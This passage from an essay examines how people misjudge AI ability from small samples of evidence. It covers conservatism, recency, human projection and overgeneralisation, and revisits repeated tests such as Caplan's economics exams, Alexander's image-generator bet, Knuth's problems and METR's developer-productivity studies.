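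Massey and Wu found this pattern in all three of their experiments and called it system neglect, because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. People under-react most where change is common and the evidence is clear, and over-react most where change is rare and the evidence is noisy. The prediction is relative, so people in a given experiment might under-react in every setting, but they should do so more in the first kind than in the second. A later experiment, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same neglect when the screen displayed the relevant probabilities.

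The experiments used urns, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for chatbots, but the comparison is useful. Free ChatGPT changed its model several times in 2026, and ten questions with definite answers give a reasonably clear signal, so its users are in the setting where under-reaction is most likely. A company whose contract fixes the model version is in the opposite position. A manager there who sees one strange answer and announces that "the AI has got worse" is probably over-reacting, because the model hasn't changed and one answer is weak evidence.

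### When the latest result counts for too much

Conservatism doesn't mean that people always stay close to their first opinion. In some conditions they give the most recent evidence too much weight, and the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a formula in 1992 that explains how. In their belief-adjustment model, a person takes her current belief as an anchor and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence:

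*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) – *R*]

*S*ₖ is a person's belief after the *k*th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is her rating of that piece. *R* is the reference point she compares the rating with, and *w*ₖ is the weight she gives the evidence. When she judges evidence simply as favourable or unfavourable, the ratings run from –1 to 1 and *R* is zero.

Recency comes from the weight given to new evidence, which depends on the current belief, *S*ₖ₋₁. The weight is α × *S*ₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β × (1 – *S*ₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind. Unfavourable evidence should therefore lower a high opinion more than a low one, and favourable evidence should raise a low opinion more than a high one. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the first prediction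 as a larger anchor, or higher current belief, giving the same disconfirming information more impact.

Someone starts with a belief of 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1, and sees one good result rated 0.6 and one bad result rated –0.6. If the good one comes first, her belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If the bad one comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The results are the same in both cases, but her final belief is higher when the good one comes last.

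*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found recency effects when the evidence was mixed. As the model predicts, the effects were larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value. They persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy rather than recency when people give a single verdict at the end of a short, simple series, because the first item sets the anchor and everything else gets one combined adjustment. The model also allows for people paying less attention as a long series goes on. That might be why early errors had a lasting effect on the trained participants in the insect experiment, even though they gave repeated ratings, for which the basic model predicts recency. But because the model can account for either result after the fact, this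 result is only weak support for it.

Research on robots is divided too. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, describe one study in which a robot's failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure, and another in which severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning. In their own experiment, 364 participants each looked at 14 images with a simulated classifier that flagged threats, in the role of either a military operator or a moderator protecting children on social media. The classifier made either no false alarms or one, which was mild or severe and came at the start, at the end or at a random point.

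Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last. When a mild error came last, trust was 3.35. One participant whose classifier had failed on the first image wrote that it went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to recency, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the military setting, trust was significantly lower after a late, severe error than after mild errors or no error. But none of the significant comparisons they report compares a late, severe error with an early, severe one, as a test of timing alone would need to. They found no significant differences in the social media setting. When they excluded participants who had seen no error, the combined effect of timing and severity also fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). The results show that a late,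 severe error reduces trust, but not how much of that reduction is due to its being late.

A severe error is a good reason to trust a system less, since even a rare mistake can be too harmful to accept. The error's position in a series of answers matters only if the system may have changed during the series. In a fixed system, 13 correct answers and one error give an estimate of 14/16, or 88%, wherever the error falls. The clerk can protect herself against both order effects by keeping a tally for each version of the chatbot and working from the totals. If she relies on her running impression, two wrong answers at the end of an otherwise good session may influence her more than they should.

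### Promotional claims and fresh measurements

A sceptic could argue that it is sensible to change your view only half as far as the evidence suggests, because developers describe nearly every release as an improvement. Somebody who believed every announcement would have a badly inflated opinion of AI by now.

Under Bayes' rule, a claim should change a belief only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when true than when false. Suppose there is a 95% chance the developer would advertise better answers if the new model had improved on questions like the clerk's, and an 80% chance if it hadn't. If she started out thinking an improvement was as likely as not, the announcement should raise her estimate only from 50% to 54%. A specific claim, such as a score on a named test that outsiders can repeat, deserves more weight because a false one is easier to expose.

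The developer didn't choose the clerk's own ten questions or mark the answers, and its marketing has no bearing on whether the chatbot calculated the holiday pay correctly. The sceptic's argument is a reason to discount the announcement, but he would be misapplying it if he also halved the effect of eight correct answers out of ten. The calculation already allows for the small number of tries, so discounting the result again for caution would count the same doubt twice.

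The clerk's measurement can still be faulty. She may have asked easier questions in the autumn, written them more carefully, or marked the answers generously because she hoped for good news. If she asked five questions in two wordings each, her ten tries are worth closer to five. If she counts them as four successes and one failure, and counts the spring tries in full, she gets 8/17, or 47%, which is close to the 44% she would reach by halving the revision. So a participant who seems conservative to a researcher may sometimes be making a fair allowance for repeated evidence. But the clerk needs a specific reason like this one to revise less, and she should stop making this allowance when she asks ten separate questions.

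Promotion can also lead people to lower their view of AI progress too far when a release falls short of what they had heard. Someone who tried GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025 might have expected a great leap and found it only somewhat better than the model she already used. Her disappointment wouldn't show that AI progress had slowed. An index that combines results from many tests, such as the one from the research institute Epoch AI, is a better guide to the pace of progress than an evening's use.

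The size of the jump she noticed also depended on which model she had used before. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, so a subscriber who had used each of them would have seen a smaller jump than someone who had last tried GPT-4. Suppose the best score on a hypothetical index rises by 12 points a year. A model released three months after the previous leader is exactly on trend if it scores 3 points more, and few people would notice that difference in an evening. Someone returning after two years would see a 24-point difference, though the rate of progress was the same.

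## Checking whether a few tasks stand in for all the others

The chatbot answered eight out of ten questions about holiday pay correctly, but the payroll clerk could infer little from this about whether it could work out pension contributions. If a new colleague had done as well, she would have had some reason to trust him with pensions, because people who are good at one payroll calculation are usually good at others. She also knows from long experience which questions people find hard.

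An AI's performance on a few tasks is a poor guide to its performance on others. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) mentions that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who saw only one of these results might trust ChatGPT with almost anything or decide it was generally incompetent, depending on which one they saw.

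### Questions that people find easy

When we judge a person, a mistake on an easy question is more informative than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak pupil gets 80% and 15%. The weak pupil is ten times as likely as the strong one to miss an easy question (20% against 2%), but only about twice as likely to miss a hard one (85% against 40%). A correct answer is more informative when the question is hard, because the strong pupil is four times as likely as the weak one to get a hard question right, but only about 1.2 times as likely to get an easy one right.

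Dreyfuss and Raux call it human projection when people reason about AI in this way, using their sense of what humans find hard. In their model, a person's idea of how difficult a task is for an AI system is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 – λ) × difficulty for the AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the person judges entirely by what humans find hard.

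To test whether this misleads people, the researchers gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test to adults online and to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 (August 2023). ChatGPT got 82% right, and the average person got 67%. But ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth of the questions no matter how hard people found them, including those almost everyone got right, so a mistake on an easy question was no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one.

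Another 911 people each estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering correctly on ten questions. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was close to its actual overall accuracy, but they were wrong about which questions it would get wrong.

The researchers then showed participants ChatGPT's answer to one question and asked them to revise their estimate for another. A success raised the estimate more when people found the answered question hard, and a failure lowered it more when they found it easy. Judging by the reported regression, a success on one of the hardest questions added about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. The difference for failures was only about 5 points, partly because the hard questions in that comparison were less hard.

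GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and its successors' errors may not be spread as evenly. The experiment is better evidence about how people reason than about where a current system will fail.

### What one answer suggests about another

People may generalise less readily between subjects than within mathematics. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

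For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise at all. Biswas and colleagues did find carry-over between unrelated tasks, but their participants had watched one assistant answer ten questions in a row, while Vafa's saw a single answer from a model they knew nothing about.

Vafa and colleagues then focused on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, an early language model, to predict which ones would. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT picked the right one about 81% of the time. A simpler model, given only whether the first answer was correct, was right 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. They also react more to errors. Across random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimates after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

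These expectations follow a pattern, but they can still be wrong. In the researchers' examples, Meta's Llama-2 70B answered one question correctly, which raised people's confidence that it would get a second one right, but it got the second wrong. In one case, it worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of three football players as they swapped positions but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

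Because of this, a better model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If she assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

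It is less certain whether this happens with real models. The researchers compared eight models, using BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4's performance matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it came last with 0.379. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

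But in that second comparison all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the ranking is based on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, rather than on how many it gives. GPT-4 could make the fewest mistakes and still come last, because people who have just seen a good answer doubt the next one less. The result is a reason to check a strong model's work rather than to choose a weaker model.

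### When a silly mistake counts for too much

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how a strange mistake affects people's willingness to use a system. They took real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. They paired wrong answers that parents had rated equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install it is no help, but it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

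The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents one kind of mistake or the other. Those who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's performance by 80% more than those who saw the more understandable ones. When offered a link either to the chatbot or to parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on opinions.

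The parents were right to think less of Dewey after seeing it fail. But parents had rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful, so the failures these participants saw were not a representative sample. How strange a mistake was also gave them little evidence of how often Dewey made mistakes.

People may also judge one system by another system's failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a person after seeing each make mistakes. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied whether one algorithm's mistake also affects how people judge other algorithms. In three of their 13 experiments, 707 people in total read a news story about a wrong decision on benefits or benefit fraud. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated,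 from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make the same kind of mistake elsewhere. Ratings were about half a point higher for algorithms in all three experiments, including one whose participants had trained or worked in technology.

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the gap could partly reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. Another experiment, with 403 people, makes that less likely. Without further information, participants rated the second algorithm at 5.28 and the second person at 4.39. When they also read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people see algorithms as more alike than humans. The note about contractors almost told participants what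 to infer, but the result suggests that a single relevant fact can correct this mistake.

In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment on whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. They proposed that it might do so by lowering people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

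Generalising from one system to another is sometimes reasonable, because two chatbots with different names may run on the same model. A fault in one is then good evidence about the other. Someone who has given up on a product should therefore check whether an alternative runs on the same model before ruling it out.

### When a good answer counts for too much

Good results in one area can lead people to give an AI system too much work. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned 60 mathematics questions, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system. After each question, they learned whether the answer was correct. Half the questions were blue and half were green. Humans got 78% of the blue questions and 23% of the green ones right, and the AI got 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who should answer ten more questions of each colour.

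| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Humans for blue, AI for green | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| Humans for both | 10.1 |

Even after 60 questions, 34% of the people whose AI had a name and typed out its answers chose it for both colours. The share fell to 15% when the researchers presented the AI as an anonymous "black box", but they changed several details at once, so we can't tell which mattered. They also chose the success rates to make this error likely.

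The researchers' explanation is that people who see the AI do far better than humans on green questions conclude that it is more able in general, and so expect it to do better on blue ones too. This mistake lost them only about one correct answer in 20, whereas rejecting the AI altogether would have lost them more than four. That tradeoff would change if a wrong blue answer meant that someone's wage went unpaid. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task well.

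### Why programming may improve faster than letter-writing

Performance may also become more uneven across tasks, if Karpathy is right that developers can improve models most where a computer scores the attempts. Running thousands of attempts at a programming problem through the same tests takes little effort, and the same attempt will normally get the same result each time.

To judge a letter of condolence, the developer has to ask people which version they prefer, or train another model to predict their preferences. People often disagree. If they agreed as weakly as the human raters in Morabito and colleagues' experiment (a correlation of about 0.3), the developer would need to average the ratings of about 21 people to get a score that correlates at 0.9 with the average from another 21. This estimate uses the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard formula for combining ratings. A model trained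 on ratings may also learn to raise its ratings in ways that don't make the letter better.

This explains why technical fields might improve faster, but there is less evidence that they do, and Karpathy gave no measurements. Progress is also easier to see where answers are easy to check, so some of the apparent difference may come from a lack of good tests in other fields. Vafa and colleagues chose questions with a single correct answer so that a computer could check the responses, and they noted that many ordinary uses, such as writing emails, have no established test. Dreyfuss and Raux likewise used only multiple-choice questions. A fair comparison would have people judge letters written by old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one, and would repeat this over several years alongside programming tests.

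Even within a single field, only some aspects of the work can be checked automatically. A program can pass all its tests and still confuse the colleague who has to change it next year. A computer can check whether a letter contains the right date and stays under 200 words, but not whether it will comfort anyone. Someone who hears that AI has become very good at programming should ask which parts of programming, and shouldn't assume that AI has improved just as much at her own work, or not at all.

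### List the tasks before you try them

The remedy is to list the kinds of task that matter to the decision, mark the ones you have tried, and make no claim about the rest. For example, the manager of a small museum who is deciding whether to pay for an AI system for her staff should write the list before she tries anything, because afterwards she may think mainly of jobs like the ones that went well. After a week, her list might look like this invented example.

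| Kind of task | Tried | Result | What she can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wall labels from a curator's notes | 10 times | 9 usable after light editing | Useful for first drafts |
| Check the sums in grant budgets | 10 times | 6 correct | Too unreliable to use unchecked |
| Summarise loan agreements | Once | Read well, but nobody compared it with the agreement | Nothing yet |
| Answer visitors' questions about wheelchair access | No | None | Nothing yet |
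| Translate a children's trail into Welsh | No | None | Nothing yet |

The loan agreement is the entry most likely to mislead her. She has learned only that the system can write a convincing summary, but she may assume it understood the agreement, because a person who wrote so clearly about a contract probably would have. She has no evidence about how well it handles Welsh, though the budget errors may lead her to expect it to do badly.

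Each kind of task needs several tries, because a system may solve one problem and fail on a very similar one, as Llama-2 did with the football players. Even if it gets ten out of ten right, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. That might be acceptable for wall labels, which a curator will read anyway, but not for telling a wheelchair user that a lift is working. The tries should also include cases that any member of staff would find easy. The manager may be inclined to skip these, but she would then miss the kind of mistake that GPT-3.5 made on simple school questions.

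If a task contains parts that could go wrong separately, she should split it. "Answer visitors' emails" includes looking up opening hours, which she can check against a list, and replying to a complaint, which she can judge only by reading the reply.

The manager can't test everything, and she can reasonably guess that a system that does well at several jobs will be better than average at the next. But people tend to take this kind of guess too far. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, participants kept expecting an AI system's abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence to the contrary. The manager can use such a guess to decide what to try next, as long as she doesn't enter it in the table as a test result.

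She can then limit her decision to the tasks she has tested. She might buy one subscription for the curator who writes the labels and leave the budgets with the bookkeeper. If she wanted the system mainly to save time on loan agreements, she should test those next, with someone comparing each summary against the full text.

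## What happened when the same tests were repeated

The museum manager's results for wall labels and budgets describe one system in one week. Next year she could check whether they still hold by giving the same tasks to the system she has then. Several people who published a verdict on AI have repeated their tests this way, or a reader has done it for them. Some of the verdicts failed within weeks, and others held up.

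### Two economics exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, published *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Friends had told him that AI could already beat most economics students, so he gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics course. The exam had six true-or-false questions requiring explanations, worth 10 points each, and two short essays worth 20 points each. Caplan had predicted a C–, but he graded ChatGPT's answers at 31 out of 100, a D on a scale where 60 earned an A. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

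A little over two months later, Barnett published *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. One of Caplan's readers had run the same exam on OpenAI's new model. Caplan gave its answers a 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in his class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years. He didn't concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

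The scores on individual questions were more uneven than the totals. The score rose from 2 to 10 on the question about the economist Paul Krugman's view of job losses, and from 6 to 17 on the one about the minimum wage. But both models wrongly denied that licensing car mechanics would raise mechanics' wages, and GPT-4 got only 3 points on that question. Anyone who had concluded in January that ChatGPT made mistakes on basic supply and demand would still have been partly right in March.

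Caplan knew which answers came from an AI when he marked them. Since he had publicly bet against it, any bias would more likely have lowered the second mark than raised it. But blind marking was possible. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam sheet by hand and had it marked along with those of 200 students. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 points out of 40.

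Caplan worried more that GPT-4 might have trained on his first post, which included his model answers. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he checked anyway by giving GPT-4 an exam for a course he had never taught before. He published the result on 3 April as *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class. This is better evidence than the repeat, because Caplan had only just written the exam and GPT-4 could not have seen the answers.

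The next day, The Big Questions' *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) reported a very different result. Steven Landsburg, who writes that blog and teaches economics at the University of Rochester, had given ChatGPT nine questions from his recent exams, and it scored 0 out of 90. Readers told him to try GPT-4, and one pointed to Caplan's new exam. A reader with a subscription then ran the questions for him, and GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 (*GPT-4 Fails Economics*).

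Switching to GPT-4 raised the grade on Caplan's exam from a D to an A but barely changed the result on Landsburg's. The two economists may have graded differently, or Landsburg's questions may have needed a kind of reasoning that GPT-4 lacked. Someone who had read only about Caplan's exam would have badly overestimated how GPT-4 would do on Landsburg's.

### Five pictures and a three-year bet

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 on a repeat test of image generators, with the terms agreed in advance. The generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they put it on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would take something close to general human-level AI, while Alexander expected ordinary improvements to be enough.

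They settled on five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, they would run each prompt ten times on the best image model available. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten pictures was right in every detail, and Alexander would win the bet with three passes. If they disagreed, the writer known as Gwern would decide. Alexander describes five rounds in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

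| Date | System | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

In the second round, Alexander counted three passes himself and announced that he had won the bet in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. After readers objected, Surge AI, a company whose staff label data for AI developers, judged the same pictures and passed only the cat in a top hat. It failed the other two because the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

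Progress looked slow or fast depending on when someone checked. Between September 2022 and January 2024, the score rose by one prompt, although prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%. Over the next 17 months, the score rose by three prompts.

The pass mark was also lenient in that a model that got each prompt right only one time in ten would still have had about a 77% chance of winning. Luck probably doesn't explain the eventual win, since Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt. Earlier models had been much less consistent across prompts. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen of Surge AI reported that nine out of ten cat pictures were correct, but that the system still failed on bells on tails and keys in mouths.

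The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming he had won the bet. But in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he disputed the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to build a whole from parts in the right relation to one another. Some of Alexander's own evidence supported this objection. GPT-4o still got the picture wrong when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

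In April 2026 Willison posted a picture that a newer model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, had made of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. That suggests image models have got better at crowded scenes. But the prompt was different, so we can't tell whether the newer model would draw the fox correctly.

### Knuth, the Super Bowl and the moon

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, judged AI twice, nearly three years apart, but on quite different tasks. On 7 April 2023 he asked a graduate student to put 20 questions to ChatGPT (Knuth, 2023). Knuth had written them all before seeing any answers, and chose most of them to test different skills.

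Knuth thought ChatGPT's prose was far better than 99% of what people write. But most of its details about the chapters of a Leon Uris novel were made up, and another answer failed to account for stock markets being closed on Saturdays. When he asked for a sentence made entirely of five-letter words, only five of the eight words had five letters. He decided that the subject was important but "emphatically not for me". By the end of May, Jessime (2023) had posted GPT-4's answers to the same questions in *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4*. This repeated the questions but not Knuth's marking, on which his verdict had depended.

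The second verdict came in *Claude’s Cycles*, which Knuth wrote on 28 February 2026 and revised a week later. It concerns a problem he had worked on for several weeks. In a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points, an arrow leads from each point to the next one in each of three directions, and an arrow that leaves the cube comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to find a rule that works for any *m* above 2 and divides all the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once.

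Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. He told it to record its progress after every attempt, repeated the instruction when it didn't, and restarted it when it stopped on errors. After about an hour, on its 31st attempt, it wrote a program that solved the problem for every odd number it tried. Stappers checked the odd numbers up to 101, and Knuth supplied the proof. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

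This was a real change of mind, but it doesn't measure how much AI had improved since 2023. In the first case, a chatbot answered quick questions on many subjects without help. In the second, an agent with a human assistant spent an hour searching for a solution to a single problem, where a program could check each attempt. We don't learn whether Opus 4.6 would have done better with the novel.

The even case is closer to a repeated test. Claude got stuck on it, and another four hours on 2 March brought some progress but no full solution. Two days later, Ho Boon Suan sent Knuth a program, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, that had worked for every even number from 8 to 200. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof. A claim that AI couldn't solve the even case would have been out of date within days. But Ho also used his own prompts, so the change of model may not explain all the difference.

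Knuth revised his opinion after trying a new task, while the blogger Twilight Patriot repeated his old tasks in *Can Machines Think Redux* and kept his opinion. The post is undated, but its mention of GPT-5.3 puts it in 2026. Eleven months earlier, he had asked various models to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number, and all of them had failed. He had also asked image generators for a scene with a third-quarter moon. They had usually drawn a full moon, sometimes a crescent, and never the right phase.

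When the tests were repeated, the models Twilight Patriot looked at got the Super Bowl list right most of the time but usually still failed the moon test. They passed the Super Bowl test by writing a short program to sort the scores. He doesn't accept this as evidence that AI now thinks as well as people do, because a person with the list of scores wouldn't need a program.

His objection is weaker than it looks, because he had originally explained the failures by saying that AI could not think about sports scores and prime numbers at the same time, and a model that writes such a program has to connect the two. A program is also a good way to get the list for anyone who just wants the list. But he is right that we learn little from the result about tasks where writing code doesn't help. He names no models and gives no counts, so "most of the time" could mean six tries out of ten or nineteen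 out of twenty.

### The study that found a 19% slowdown

METR's study of programmers was far more careful than any of these tests, and METR has found it much harder to repeat. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve). Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job.

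The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them and not on the other 110. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers could tell long jobs from short ones fairly well, so they weren't careless about time in general. But many hours of using AI had hardly changed their opinion of how much time it saved them, which is a good reason to time the work as well as ask for impressions.

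Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. The researchers called this analysis speculative because 246 jobs are too few to divide into many groups.

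They also warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers. METR's announcement, which Tsai (2025) quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools*, called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting".

METR began a second study in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). The study had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

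| | First study | Second study, returning developers | Second study, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later estimate rules out that AI made no difference. But the returning developers' result probably changed. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, chance alone would produce a change that large only about 2% of the time. The calculation assumes that both studies sampled developers and jobs in the same way, which they didn't.

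By late 2025 many developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they held back some jobs to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If she submits all ten to the study, the measured saving is 25% of her time. If she holds back the five that AI would speed up, the measured saving is zero.

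METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though the lower pay may also have put people off. Other faults could push the figures either way. For instance, some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily say how long the first job had taken. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speedups from 5% to 25% depending on its assumptions, some of which were chosen to favour large effects. METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and a return to giving everyone the same jobs.

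Later accounts mentioned few of these doubts. When the first study came out, the blogger lmorchard saw plenty of people respond with "I told you so". In April 2026, two months after the update, Moon (2026) wrote that the headline finding hadn't changed. Moon also described a comparison with "matched developers" who had no AI, although METR had compared the same people's work with and without AI. Other posts made the opposite mistake. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected claims that new research had found an 18% productivity boost.

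The second study changed the estimate for the original developers from 19% slower to 18% faster, but as late as August 2026 an academic review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), stated that the estimate was "essentially unchanged". METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" may be partly to blame, since a hurried reader could take it for a slowdown of about the same size as before. Other people missed the update. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls the original result being "all over the place" and says its writer came across the February correction only some time after it appeared.

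Anyone who quotes the 19% today should say when it was measured and which developers and kind of work it covers. They should add that METR thinks the effect has probably changed since then but could not measure by how much.

### Research papers that failed twice

Some results stay much the same when researchers change the system. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use, and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

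The agent did all the programming without help, and the authors found its first ideas reasonable. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of trying a new approach. In one project, it stopped seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The researchers wondered whether OpenClaw, the harness they had used, was limiting the model, so they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This time the agent found and used a suitable set of real data, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

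The second run makes it less likely that a poor harness caused the first failure. It is weak evidence about progress, because the two models were about the same age. There were only two papers, and the authors who marked the agent's work knew that an AI had written it, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the team also disclose that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

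Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to use more papers and newer models, including Opus 5. Until someone does that, the verdict applies only to the systems of summer 2026 and doesn't establish whether GPT-6 Astra would pass or fail.

### Why reversals are easier to find

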